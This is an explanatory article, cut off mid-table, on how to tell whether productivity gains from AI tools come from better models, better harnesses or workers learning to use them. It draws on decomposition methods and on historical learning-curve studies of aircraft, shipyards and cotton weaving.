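# Better models or better use: separating capability growth from adoption lag in AI-assisted productivity

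## Why is it unclear what raises output when an organisation uses AI?

AI-assisted productivity is the amount people produce per hour of work using AI tools. Most of these tools run on large language models, programs that generate text and code in reply to written instructions. Some businesses have seen output rise after buying AI tools. It is hard to tell whether the rise came from better models or from better use of existing ones, because models and the way people use them usually improve in the same months.

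In a hypothetical example, an insurer gives its 400 claims handlers an AI assistant in January to summarise files and draft letters. By December, they close 25 percent more claims per hour. The supplier replaces the model behind the assistant in March, June and October. Meanwhile, the handlers are still learning which files the original model summarises badly, how much of a policy to paste in, and when it is quicker to write a letter by hand. Some don't use the assistant until summer. The finance director can't tell how much of the 25 percent increase came from the new models and how much from changes in how her staff used the assistant.

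### The basic terms

Productivity is output divided by the inputs used to produce it. For the insurer, that means claims closed per hour. Economists who study whole countries often prefer total factor productivity (TFP), which divides output by labour and capital together. When TFP rises, the economy gets more from the same workers and machines.

Capability is what a model can do under test conditions, whether or not anyone uses it that way. One common measure is the length of the tasks a model can finish. According to OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), a policy paper from the maker of ChatGPT, the best models of 2022 could reliably complete tasks that take a human expert about one minute, and by January 2026 the figure had passed 30 minutes. These results describe what the models can do, but the insurer's handlers may never give their assistant anything longer than a paragraph.

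Workers also use a model through a harness, the software that gives it files, tools and instructions, and it matters a good deal which harness they have. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise & Edu release notes* list a model, GPT-6.1 Terra, that works in the company's Work and Codex products (Codex is its coding tool) but not in the ordinary chat window. An employee who uses only the chat window gets nothing from Terra, however much they practise.

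Adoption lag is the delay between a tool becoming available and an organisation getting its full benefit. If the assistant could have saved each handler an hour a day from January, but the handlers only start saving that hour in October, the lag is nine months. Part of the delay is learning. A learning curve plots how well someone does a job against their experience of doing it, and it typically climbs fast and then flattens. Using AI tools well is partly a matter of judgement. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), which reports a randomised experiment, defines the skill as the ability to elicit, evaluate and apply what a model produces, and compares the training it needs to the training in modelling that spreadsheets once required. *Position* (2026), a paper on why adopting AI does not guarantee higher productivity, describes a best case in which everyone's curve converges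 on effective use. In practice some workers gain quickly while others struggle.

The rest of the delay is diffusion, the spread of a technology across people, firms and tasks. Inside an organisation, diffusion has both breadth, the share of workers who use the tool, and intensity, how much of their work they use it for. If 320 of the 400 handlers use the assistant, each on a quarter of their claims, breadth is 80 percent but they use AI on only about 20 percent of all claims. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes what seems to be a similar pattern among US workers, calling adoption "widespread but shallow".

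### A tool that changes while people learn it

Earlier technologies improved too. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the US Federal Reserve (2026), lists continued improvement of the core technology as a feature of general-purpose technologies, alongside wide diffusion and knock-on inventions. AI is unusual in who makes the changes and how often. A factory that wanted a better motor had to buy one, and the invoice recorded the date. A bookkeeper who had learnt a spreadsheet formula could expect it to give the same answer after the next upgrade. A company that subscribes to an AI assistant may get a new model every few months without asking, and the same instruction can then produce a different result.

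An employee who used ChatGPT throughout 2026 without changing how they worked would still have used several different models. On 13 February, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, GPT-5 and several other models from ChatGPT. It automatically moved assistants that customers had built on those models to the nearest newer equivalent, although business customers could keep GPT-4o in theirs until 3 April. When GPT-5.5 arrived, all company and university workspaces switched to the newest models by default, and the older ones remained available only for a limited transition period (OpenAI, *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*). GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol followed on 17 November (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*).

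Replacing a model can also set people back. OpenAI's *What to expect when models change* warns customers that even subtle changes in a model's responses may affect their workflows. Blake (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* that when the company announced a retirement date for the model in November, some of its fans complained that GPT-6.2 was worse. Complaints from attached users are weak evidence about output, but a setback is plausible. A handler who has spent months learning how one model responds loses some of that knowledge when the model is replaced, so an upgrade could raise what she might eventually do and lower what she does that week.

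### The case for better use

One view is that most of the gain is already available from tools people have. OpenAI calls the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them a "capability overhang". It measured this gap among subscribers to the same ChatGPT plan by comparing how much reasoning text the model generated for each person. A subscriber at the 95th percentile used seven times as much as the median subscriber, and almost three times as much per message. Among active users of ChatGPT's paid Enterprise version, 19 percent had never tried its data analysis feature and 12 percent had never used search. Simo, an OpenAI executive, also argues in *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026* that models can do far more than most people experience day to day.

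These figures are limited evidence about output because reasoning text measures how much work the model does, not how much the user gets done. Heavy users may also have harder jobs, and OpenAI sells the tools it wants people to use more. OpenAI adds that workers who use the advanced features save more time, but the workers reported the savings themselves, and such reports can be badly wrong. The economist Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, summarises a 2025 trial by the evaluation group METR in which 16 experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20 percent faster, when it had made them 19 percent slower.

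Better support for the view that organisations are limiting the gains from AI comes from people who are trying to achieve those gains. In *AI's anti-change agents*, Peck (2026) describes a dinner where human-resources executives discussed whether individual use can turn into gains for the organisation. Some thought that entire workflows would need a redesign first. Brian Elliott, a workplace consultant, told Peck that almost every company has individuals who report gains but no results to show for them at the level of the firm. Imas suggests this is because jobs are bundles of tasks, so a developer who writes code twice as fast still waits for reviews and sits in meetings. Participants in experiments also often get training in the tool, whereas only 36 percent of workers in a survey by the consultancy BCG felt properly trained. Measured productivity may even dip at first, while a firm spends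 time on learning and reorganising that does not count as output (economists call this the productivity J-curve). If all this is right, today's models are good enough for a large gain, but organisations have to change to get it.

### The case for better models

On the other reading, output rises when models improve, because a better model can do work that the old one could not. A model that can reliably finish only one-minute tasks will not take over a half-hour task, however well the user words the request. Imas, who expects training and reorganisation to matter, also notes that agents such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, were beginning to automate tasks that people had done by hand only weeks before. Companies would have had little time to retrain staff in those weeks.

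Better models can also be cheaper. According to OpenAI's own figures, reported by Rojas, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. An assistant that costs a third as much becomes worth using on small claims that did not justify the cost before, even if handlers learn nothing new. The growth in merged code at Anthropic (code changes its engineers have accepted into its products) is also consistent with changes in the models raising output, though the engineers were gaining experience over the same period.

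It is unclear how far gains in AI test scores translate into an organisation's output. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists expected large advances in capability by 2030 without dramatically different economic outcomes, and some gave slow and uneven diffusion as the reason.

The two readings also overlap. OpenAI believes the overhang of unused capability grows with each new model. Someone who tells the insurer in December that its gains are "already there" in the tools may be talking about a model released in November.

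### What hangs on the answer

Gains from using an existing model better must level off, because they end once every handler uses the assistant wherever it helps, as well as anyone can. Gains from new models can continue for as long as the models keep improving, and nobody knows how long that will be.

The difference is easy to see in the arithmetic of Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute. To a first approximation, their model gives the effect of AI on TFP as a product of four numbers:

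gain in TFP ≈ *s* × *m* × *d* × *a*

Here *s* is labour's share of national income, 0.6. The share of the economy's tasks that AI affects is *m*, and *d* is the share of occasions on which people use AI for those tasks. The gain in output on each such occasion is *a*, measured in logarithms, so 0.30 means roughly 35 percent more output. Both *m* and *d* follow S-shaped curves. The ceiling for *m* is 62 percent, the share of tasks that are cognitive work, and the ceiling for *d* is 100 percent. *a* follows a straight line and has no ceiling.

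The model starts in mid-2026 with *m* = 0.14 and *d* = 0.10. With *a* at 0.30, AI adds about 0.25 percent to TFP. If AI models stopped improving and everyone caught up, so that *d* rose to 1 while the other terms stayed fixed, the gain would rise tenfold to about 2.5 percent and stay there.

That ceiling could be too low. The starting values for *a* come from field trials and leading firms. Korinek and colleagues note that these values are only about a quarter of the 1.6 that another study estimated from people's conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. If users could reach 1.6 with the models they have, the same rough arithmetic would put the ceiling near 13 percent. People in the field might be using AI poorly, or the estimate from conversations might be too high. A rise in *a* could therefore come from better models or from better practice, and the formula doesn't separate the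 two.

The forecasts are very sensitive to these inputs. In the paper's modest scenario *a* stays at 0.30 and GDP in 2030 is 1.6 percent higher than it would be without AI. In the extreme scenario *a* climbs to 0.80, the other terms rise too, and GDP is 32 percent higher. The paper attaches no probabilities to either. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets these inputs beside those of two well-known 2024 forecasts, one by Daron Acemoglu and one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, which use a similar formula:

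| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek and colleagues, modest | Korinek and colleagues, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work within AI's reach | 20% | 60% | 20% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 23% | 50% | 20% | 60% |
| Cost saving on each use | 27% | 40% | 26% | 55% |
| Gain in TFP, percentage points a year | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 2.10 |

Acemoglu's forecast and Aghion and Bunel's differ about tenfold, mostly because of the top two rows. The forecasts differ more on how much work AI will reach, and how much of that work firms will hand over, than on how much AI helps when someone uses it. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found something similar among experts more widely. The experts' disagreement came mainly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from beliefs about how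 fast AI would progress.

The insurer's finance director faces the same uncertainty when she sets next year's budget. OpenAI charges software developers $8 per million tokens (short chunks of text) sent to GPT-6.2 Astra and $2 for GPT-6.2 Sol. If the 25 percent came mostly from handlers getting better at the job, she would do well to buy the cheaper model, keep it for as long as the supplier allows, and spend the difference on training and on redesigning how claims move through the office. If it came mostly from the model replacements in March, June and October, a long contract for one model would be a mistake, as would an expensive course on its quirks. She would instead want early access to each new release and staff who can test it quickly.

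Some evidence suggests that the training budget matters. In a study of more than 12,000 European firms that Imas summarises, AI adoption raised labour productivity by 4 percent on average, and each extra percentage point of spending on workforce training was associated with a further gain of 5.9 percentage points. This evidence is not conclusive, because firms that spend heavily on training may be better run in other ways, and the data end in 2024, before most of the models in the insurer's story existed.

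## How can a rise in output be divided into parts?

When the insurer's finance director asks how much of her 25 percent gain came from new models, the answer depends on how many claims her handlers would have closed in December if the supplier had left the January model in place. Economists call an imagined outcome like this a counterfactual. Each part of a gain is the difference between two outcomes, and usually at least one of them is a counterfactual.

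The model effect is the change in output when a new model replaces the old one and users keep working as they did before. The learning effect is the change when users improve their practice and the model stays the same. The breadth effect is the change when more people take up the tool, while the model and the way people use it stay the same. Intensity can have its own effect in the same way, but the example below leaves it out. The interaction is the part of a gain that appears only when the model and the practice both improve. For example, a handler who learns to paste in a whole policy may gain little if the old model makes mistakes on long documents, and a new model that works well on long documents does nothing for a handler who still pastes in one paragraph.

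Biewen (2013), in *Additive Decompositions with Interaction Effects*, gives an exact formula, which he devised for changes in wages and incomes. Let *f* be output, with the first subscript for the model and the second for the practice, 0 meaning old and 1 meaning new:

*f*₁₁ − *f*₀₀ = (*f*₁₀ − *f*₀₀) + (*f*₀₁ − *f*₀₀) + [(*f*₁₁ − *f*₀₁) − (*f*₁₀ − *f*₀₀)]

Here *f*₁₀ − *f*₀₀ is the model effect, *f*₀₁ − *f*₀₀ is the learning effect, and the square bracket is the interaction. The interaction is what the new model adds for people with the new practice minus what it adds for people with the old practice. If the new model adds the same amount for both, the interaction is zero.

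### One firm, six answers

A hypothetical accountancy firm has 100 people who would each produce one unit of work a week without AI, for a total of 100. In January, 20 of them use an AI assistant and each produces 10 percent more than they would without it, which brings the total to 102. By December, 60 people use it and each produces 25 percent more than without it, for a total of 115. AI's contribution has risen from 2 percent of no-AI output to 15 percent, a gain of 13 percentage points.

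During the year the firm got a new model, and its staff also got better at using the assistant. Suppose that trials show what each change does by itself. The new model with the old practice gives each user a gain of 15 percent, and the new practice with the old model gives 14 percent. So the model alone adds 5 points per user, better practice alone adds 4, and both together add 15. The interaction is the remaining 6. Multiplying the gain per user by the share of staff who use AI gives AI's contribution in every possible version of the firm:

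| | Gain per user | AI's contribution if 20% use it | AI's contribution if 60% use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, old practice | 10% | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| New model, old practice | 15% | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| Old model, new practice | 14% | 2.8 | 8.4 |
| New model, new practice | 25% | 5.0 | 15.0 |

The arithmetic assumes that latecomers gain as much as early users, though real latecomers may not. Only two of the eight contributions, January's 2.0 and December's 15.0, actually occurred.

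A common way to divide the 13 points is to start from January and change one thing at a time until the firm looks like it did in December. If the model changes first, AI's contribution rises from 2.0 to 3.0, so the new model is credited with 1 point. If the model changes last, better practice and wider use have already raised the contribution to 8.4, and the new model raises it to 15.0, so it is credited with 6.6 points. The credit differs because the new model adds 5 points of output for each of 20 people when it comes first, but 11 points for each of 60 when it comes last.

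With three changes there are six possible orders:

| Order of the changes | Model | Learning | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, learning, breadth | 1.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| Model, breadth, learning | 1.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Learning, model, breadth | 2.2 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| Learning, breadth, model | 6.6 | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| Breadth, model, learning | 3.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Breadth, learning, model | 6.6 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
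| Average | 3.4 | 3.0 | 6.6 |

Every row is correct and adds up to 13, but the model's share ranges from 8 to 51 percent. Biewen proves that the order makes no difference only when there are no interactions of any kind, including those between breadth and the other two changes. His extreme example is East Germany after reunification in 1990, when unemployment and the income gap between people with and without jobs both rose sharply. Adding the higher unemployment to the incomes of 1990, when the gap was small, barely changes the distribution of income, but adding it to the incomes of a few years later changes the distribution enormously.

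The new model's contribution depends on what else has changed. If the firm had bought the model in January and changed nothing else, it would have gained 1 point. If it went back to the old model now and people kept their new habits, it would lose 6.6 points, which is the figure a partner needs when deciding whether to renew the contract. Adding up either kind of figure for every change does not give the actual rise of 13 points. If the managers in charge of software, training and recruitment of new users each claim what the firm would lose without their work, the claims total 22.6 points. If each reports only what their own change would have done alone, the total is 5.8.

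Researchers have to choose the order in which to count the changes too. In the replay experiment on image generators in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024), Jahani, Manning and colleagues changed the model first, so the part of the gain they credit to users also includes the interaction between the model and user changes.

### Averaging over the orders

The last row of the table is a solution that economists often use. It comes from game theory, where it is used to share winnings among players who earned them together. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described each player's value as the "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". That is, a player's value is the amount the winnings rise when that player joins the team, averaged over every order in which the players could join. Shorrocks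 (2013), in *Decomposition procedures for distributional analysis*, applied the idea to inequality, with causes in place of players.

For the accountancy firm the players are the model, learning and breadth. The model comes first in two of the six orders and last in two. It comes second once after learning and once after breadth. Its Shapley value is therefore

⅓ × 1.0 + ⅙ × (2.2 + 3.0) + ⅓ × 6.6 = 3.4

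The same sum gives 3.0 to learning and 6.6 to breadth. Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, list four properties that only this method has together. The parts add up to the whole, the order of the changes makes no difference, and a cause that never affects the outcome gets nothing. Finally, rescaling the outcome rescales every part by the same factor, and adding two outcomes adds their parts, so counting work in hours instead of days leaves every share unchanged.

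These are good reasons to prefer the average to an order that someone picked to make the software budget look good. But the average divides the interaction by convention. In a worked example by Audoly and colleagues, two inputs multiply each other and each gets half of the product. The accountancy firm's 13 points can be broken down in the same way. The new model alone adds 1.0, learning alone 0.8 and breadth alone 4.0. The other 7.2 points come from combinations of changes: 1.2 from the new model with the new practice, 2.0 from the new model with more users, 1.6 from the new practice with more users, and 2.4 that needed all three. The Shapley value gives the model its own 1.0, half of the 1.2, half of the 2.0 and a third of the 2.4. The total is 3.4, but a reader who sees only that figure can't tell that more than half of the whole gain was joint.

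Biewen makes this objection in general terms. He argues that the Shapley method, though not wrong, forces a division even where part of the effect belongs to several causes at once. He also points out that splitting one cause into several can change the shares of the others. Suppose the finance director of the accountancy firm wants only two numbers, one for the model and one for "how we use it". Learning and breadth then count as a single change, which leaves two orders. The model's value becomes the average of 1.0 and 6.6, which is 3.8 instead of 3.4, although nothing about the firm has changed. It is also odd that in half of the orders staff learn their new habits before the new model arrives, since people pick up some of those habits only by working with it.

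Logarithms help a little because they turn multiplication into addition. AI's contribution grew 7.5-fold, the product of a threefold rise in users and a 2.5-fold rise in the gain per user. On a log scale, the rise in users accounts for about 55 percent of that growth, whichever factor is counted first. But the new model alone multiplies the gain per user by 1.5, and better practice alone multiplies it by 1.4. Together these make only 2.1, so part of the 2.5-fold rise still can't be credited to either alone. The log split also divides the growth rate of AI's contribution, while the partners care about units of work.

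When the parts multiply each other, none of them has a single true percentage. A claim that new models produced 26 percent of a firm's AI gain (3.4 out of 13) is neither right nor wrong until its author states which model replaced which, how skilled the users were at that point and how many there were. If there is room for only one figure, the Shapley average is a defensible choice, but publishing the table of eight contributions is better because anyone can work out the other splits from it.

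### Where improvements to the harness belong

A harness can improve while the model and the users stay the same. For example, the accountancy firm's supplier might release a version of the assistant that reads clients' ledgers directly. The resulting gain is neither a model effect nor a learning effect as defined above, and it can be large. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) kept the model fixed on 169 coding tasks and changed how the harness shortened old material as the model's context (the text it can take in at once) filled up. The number of tasks the model solved completely rose from 43 to 72. However, Lewis deliberately made the context small, and better trimming should help most when the context is small.

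Under more ordinary conditions, the harness's effect is harder to find. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three widely used coding harnesses and also reran each model with nothing changed. No harness led consistently. On the hardest tasks, swapping the harness changed the outcome of 13 percent of tasks at the median, and so did rerunning the same set-up. Particular pairings were exceptions. The OpenCode harness trailed its two rivals by 8 to 9 percentage points with one model but beat one of them by 14 with another. So the harness interacts with the model, much as practice does. Newer versions of a harness are not reliably better either. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) followed 35 releases of one coding harness on a fixed model. The amount of text the model processed nearly doubled, with no overall improvement in the tasks it solved.

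*Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) used 166 public results from a coding test to estimate how much of the variation in ability was associated with the model and how much with the harness, also called the scaffold. Across all the results, the model accounted for 53 percent, the harness for 38 percent and the particular pair for 9 percent. But 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one harness, so for most of them the split depends on the assumptions of the statistical method. Among the 35 results where models and harnesses were crossed, the model accounted for 81 percent, the harness for 14 and the pair for 5. That sample is small, and the model's share could plausibly be anywhere from 54 to 93 percent.

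Where to count the interaction between model and harness is again a matter of convention. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of medical tasks, includes it in its "harness share". Here the interaction is 5 percent, so counting it with the harness would raise the harness's share from 14 percent to 19, and counting it with the model would raise the model's share from 81 percent to 86.

These shares describe differences among a set of systems on a test, so they can't be used as shares of a firm's gain. If nearly all the systems have decent harnesses, the harness will explain little of the difference between them. But a firm that moves its staff from a bare chat window to an assistant with access to its files could still get most of its gain from the harness.

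The cleanest solution is to count the harness as a fourth part, though the firm then has 16 combinations to measure and 24 possible orders for the changes. Often nobody can change the harness separately from the model. For example, customers can get GPT-6.1 Terra only with certain harnesses. In such cases, the result is best reported as the combined effect of the new model and harness. If the firm's own staff wrote the instructions and built the links to its files, that work fits better under learning, since it is part of how they improved their practice.

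### What counts as output

Counting the accountancy firm's output in "units of work" involves another choice. METR (2026) shows how much it matters with the example of a software engineer who works eight hours a day. Before AI, she writes four documents and four pull requests (proposed code changes) a day, each taking an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request, and she uses the time saved to write more of them, so she now produces four documents and eight pull requests a day.

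With AI, her old day's work would take six hours instead of eight, a 33 percent gain. Her new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, a 50 percent gain. The rise in the value of her work lies between the two, depending on how well extra pull requests make up for documents she didn't write. If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises by 41 percent. The gap between these figures widens quickly as AI gets faster. In a second example, AI cuts the time for a pull request from five hours to one, and the gains are 67 percent for the old work, 124 percent for value and 200 percent for the new work.

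*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) proves that value falls between the other two if people divide their time as well as possible and doubling every task would double the value. Economists have long known the same result for the cost of living, where the estimate depends on whether they price last year's shopping basket or this year's. But workers may misjudge where AI helps them, and then value can fall outside that range.

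The worst case is what Cunningham and Whitfill call a "Cadillac task", something a person does only because AI has made it easy. One of them began building personal apps when a model became good enough to produce a working one in a single attempt. The time saved looks huge, minutes instead of months, but he had hardly built any before, which suggests they weren't worth much to him. Such tasks can also distort the split between model and learning. If the extra output from the accountancy firm's new model consists of slide decks no client wanted, the model effect (with the model changed first) is still 1 point when the firm counts tasks but close to zero when it counts value.

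People's estimates of how much time AI saves them differ from their estimates of how much more they produce. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), which reports another survey, found a correlation of 0.008, practically zero, between the time people said they had saved and the change in how much they produced. Random errors in people's estimates would also push a correlation towards zero, so this doesn't prove that saved time is wasted, but a firm can't use time saved to measure output.

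Even timed tasks can yield different estimates of AI's effect. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reanalysed METR's trial of experienced programmers and found that the same 246 tasks support a slowdown of 19 or 24 percent, depending on which quantity the analyst estimates. The choice can also change the sign of the effect. In an example he constructs, AI lengthens the typical task by 10.5 percent but cuts total hours by 10.4 percent, because it saves time on the long tasks. He recommends comparing total hours, which is probably what most managers have in mind.

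Lijo also objects to counting hours without counting mistakes. He imagines two analysts who get the same AI draft of a brief that takes 90 minutes by hand. One checks the figures, corrects two and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six. Lijo proposes reporting the extra errors next to the time saved and calculating how long an error would have to take to correct for the two to cancel out. A tool that saves 18 minutes a task and lets through three more errors per hundred tasks is worth having only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to correct.

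In Lijo's mathematical model of checking, a sensible worker responds to a better AI model by checking less, which saves time but lets through about as many errors as before, until the AI is so reliable that checking isn't worthwhile. Anything that makes checking quicker, such as a better routine for comparing figures with their sources, reduces errors too. A firm that counts hours could therefore credit the AI model with most of its gain, whereas one that counts errors could credit its staff. The theory has had little testing, and Lijo's own experiment used an AI reviewer instead of people. When he told the reviewer that drafts contained a tenth as many errors as they really did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and the share of briefs that went out with a wrong figure rose from zero to 22.5 percent. If staff gradually start checking too little in the same way, a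 firm that records only their hours will count the time saved as a learning effect.

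## How did economists separate learning from better machines before AI?

Long before language models existed, factory owners bought better machines while their workers were still getting used to the old ones. Output per hour rose, but both the machines and the workers' growing experience could have contributed. To separate the two effects, economists looked for workplaces where the machines stayed the same for years. Such workplaces are rare, and in some of them more had changed than people first thought.

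### Wright's curve

The best-known learning curve comes from aircraft. In 1936 Theodore Wright, an engineer at the American manufacturer Curtiss-Wright, reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by a constant share each time the total number built doubled:

*C*ₙ = *C*₁ × *n*⁻ᵇ

Here *n* is the number of planes built so far, *C*₁ is the cost of the first, and *b* sets how fast the cost falls. Each doubling of *n* multiplies the cost by 2⁻ᵇ. Wright put that factor at 80 percent for labour, which makes *b* about 0.32. Engineers called this the "Eighty Per Cent Curve" or the "Minus One-third Curve", since 2 to the power of minus one third is about 0.79. RAND's *An Airframe Production Function* uses both names.

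If the first plane takes 100,000 hours, an 80 percent curve gives 80,000 hours after two planes, 64,000 after four, 51,200 after eight and about 22,700 after a hundred. The next 20 percent saving takes another hundred planes. According to *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, Wright's figure was the average over all the planes so far. If two planes average 80,000 hours, the second took only 60,000. Many later studies apply the formula to the latest unit instead, so the second plane takes 80,000 hours. Two firms that both quote an 80 percent curve may therefore mean different things.

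Thompson (2012) points out in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* that Wright did not call his result a learning curve. Wright offered three explanations for it: workers get better with practice, the time spent setting up machines is spread over more planes, and better tooling lets less skilled people do the work. Only practice is a learning effect in the sense used for the insurer's handlers. Tooling belongs with better machines, and the saving on set-up time would appear even if nobody learned anything.

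Wright's formula can also overstate the effect of experience, because cumulative output usually grows over time and some progress would have happened anyway. The link between output and time was weaker during the Second World War, when military need rather than falling prices determined how much each factory made. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer used American wartime production to separate the two effects, and attributed about half of the fall in costs to experience and half to a trend independent of it. Leaving out that trend would have roughly doubled the estimated effect of experience.

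### Factories that kept the same machines

The owners of the Horndal ironworks in Sweden made no new investment for 15 years, yet output per hour rose by nearly 2 percent a year, or about a third in total. Kenneth Arrow, who made the case famous in *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (1962), took it from the Swedish economist Erik Lundberg and concluded that only learning from experience could explain it. That reasoning holds if nothing else changed, but Horndal's managers could have altered the mix of products or the pace of work without buying new equipment.

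Arrow's own theory fits Horndal rather badly. He argued that people who repeat the same task soon stop improving and need new problems to keep learning, so he measured experience by the total of past investment in new machines. By that measure, Horndal's workers should have learned nothing, because there was no new investment. If he was right about repetition, a steady supply of new AI models might keep people learning for longer than a fixed tool would.

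American shipyards in the Second World War seemed to offer a better test. They built some 2,700 Liberty ships, cargo vessels of one standard design, and the labour hours per ship fell steeply. Economists had little information on the yards' equipment and tended to treat the fall as learning. Peter Thompson found records of investment and of defects in the ships at the National Archives. In a 1997 draft, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, he studied Calship, one of the largest yards, and found that more capital per worker, lower quality, new production methods and fuller use of the yard accounted for virtually all of the productivity gain. He measured quality by the chance that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to endanger its crew.

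The published article, Thompson (2001), has the same title but makes a more modest claim. The estimated rate of learning depends heavily on whether the calculation includes the new capital data. The yards also achieved part of the measured gain at the expense of quality, so counting only hours per ship would count time saved through careless work as a gain from experience. The safest conclusion is that capital explains much of what earlier studies had credited to learning, and that some learning probably remains.

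### Cotton weaving and the third loom

The most detailed attempt to separate learning from better machines concerns cotton weaving. An American weaver in 1902 produced over 25 times as much cloth per hour as a handloom weaver had a century earlier. Bessen (2012), *More Machines, Better Machines…or Better Workers?*, attributes much of the growth in nineteenth-century weaving productivity to better workers. The figures below come from an earlier draft, Bessen (2008), *More Machines or Better Machines?*.

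Bessen modelled how a weaver spent each hour. A power loom stops whenever a thread breaks or a bobbin runs out, and stands idle until the weaver fixes it. A beginner might keep a loom running only 20 percent of the time. From weaving manuals, patents, trade publications and timings on working museum looms, Bessen estimated how often each kind of stop occurred and how long it took to fix. He then calculated what each major invention saved when mills first adopted it. The inventions saved labour only modestly more than they saved loom time, so they could not explain the sevenfold rise in looms per weaver over the century. Bessen adds that the same invention would have had a different effect at another date, because its value depended on the other equipment and on the weavers' skill; the same was true of the accountancy firm's new model.

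To find what was missing, he studied one weaving room at the Lawrence Company in Lowell, Massachusetts. It had 144 looms, and apart from a possible retrofit the mill used the same ones until 1867. Payroll records give each weaver's monthly output from 1833 to 1855. Between 1835 and 1855, output per weaver rose 2.9 percent a year, while output per loom hardly changed, going from 3.9 to 3.8 yards an hour. The average weaver went from tending 1.8 looms to 3.4.

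Bessen divided the 2.9 percent as follows:

| Possible source | Percentage points a year | How he estimated it |
|---|---|---|
| Mills using more looms because wages had risen | At most 0.1 | Wages rose only 9.6 percent, and a loom is a poor substitute for a weaver |
| Inventions and small technical improvements | At most 0.3 | Trend in weavers' output after allowing for their experience |
| Skill and knowledge gained on the job | About 2.5 | The remainder |

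The middle row is the strongest part of the method. Once Bessen allowed for weavers' experience and the number of looms they tended, output grew by only about 0.01 percent a year. Two known technical changes might have added 7 percent over the 20 years, which works out to the table's 0.3 percent a year.

The last row is a remainder, so it includes anything Bessen failed to measure, and the obvious candidate is effort. Some historians of Lowell argued that the owners simply made weavers work harder. Bessen responds with evidence from 1842, when the mills moved weavers from two looms to three during a depression. The weavers couldn't keep up, so the mills slowed the looms by about 15 percent, and the looms took about a year and a half to return to their old speed. If extra effort alone had raised output, output should have been highest in June and July 1842, when weavers had the third loom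 and the pay per yard had not yet fallen. Instead it showed no clear rise until early 1844, a year after the last pay cut. The lost output, about 15 percent of a loom's annual output, is also close to the 18 percent that Bessen calculated from the time new weavers took to learn on two looms and on three.

This is good evidence that learning mattered, though Bessen accepts that weavers with three looms may also have worked harder. The same dispute arises in comparisons between countries. Around 1900, weavers in Britain and America tended many more looms than weavers in India or Japan, using much the same machines. The economic historian Gregory Clark concluded that workers in the richer countries worked harder, whereas Bessen thinks they had learned more.

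Many of the weavers who received a third loom in 1842 already had long experience. They could not learn to run three looms until the owners gave them three, so years on the job were a poor measure of skill. Bessen (2003), in *Technology and Learning by Factory Workers*, found that adding the third loom would have been unprofitable for the owners before 1842. By 1842, cloth was cheaper, so output lost during training cost less, and weavers were staying longer. Similarly, an insurer's claims handlers who have used an AI assistant for a year on short letters may know nothing about giving it a whole claim, because nobody has let them try.

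The split between learning and better machines also depends on the period. There were few loom inventions at mid-century, which is why the Lawrence records isolate learning so well. Over the whole century, output per weaver grew about 3.2 percent a year, and Bessen attributes 2.1 percentage points of that to inventions and other changes and 1.0 to learning.

### When a new machine replaces the old one

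Few workers keep the same machine for 20 years. In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard found that a commercial aircraft maker's costs did not fit a simple learning curve because the firm's experience faded over time. Only some of this experience carried over from one generation of aircraft to the next. Researchers have since added forgetting and learning from other firms to the standard curve, as Lapré describes in *Inside the Learning Curve*.

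Economists have disagreed about whether switching to a better technology raises productivity immediately. Robert Solow's book *Learning from ‘Learning by Doing’* combines steady improvement from experience with innovations that arrive at random, each of which cuts the labour needed at once. In Boyan Jovanovic and Yaw Nyarko's model, from *Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology* (1996), a better technology can make a skilled worker less productive at first, because some of the worker's skill applied only to the old one.

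Their worker has to guess the best way to use a tool, and produces more the closer the guess. In simplified form:

output = *A* × (1 − *u* − *w*)

*A* is the quality of the tool, *u* is the worker's uncertainty about how to use it, which shrinks with practice, and *w* is bad luck that practice can't remove. In an invented example, the old tool has *A* = 1, the new one has *A* = 1.2, and *w* is 0.05 for both. On the old tool, a novice has *u* = 0.5 and an expert has *u* = 0.05. After switching, a worker's uncertainty is half of what it was on the old tool, plus 0.25 for whatever is unfamiliar about the new one.

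| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Old tool | 0.45 | 0.90 |
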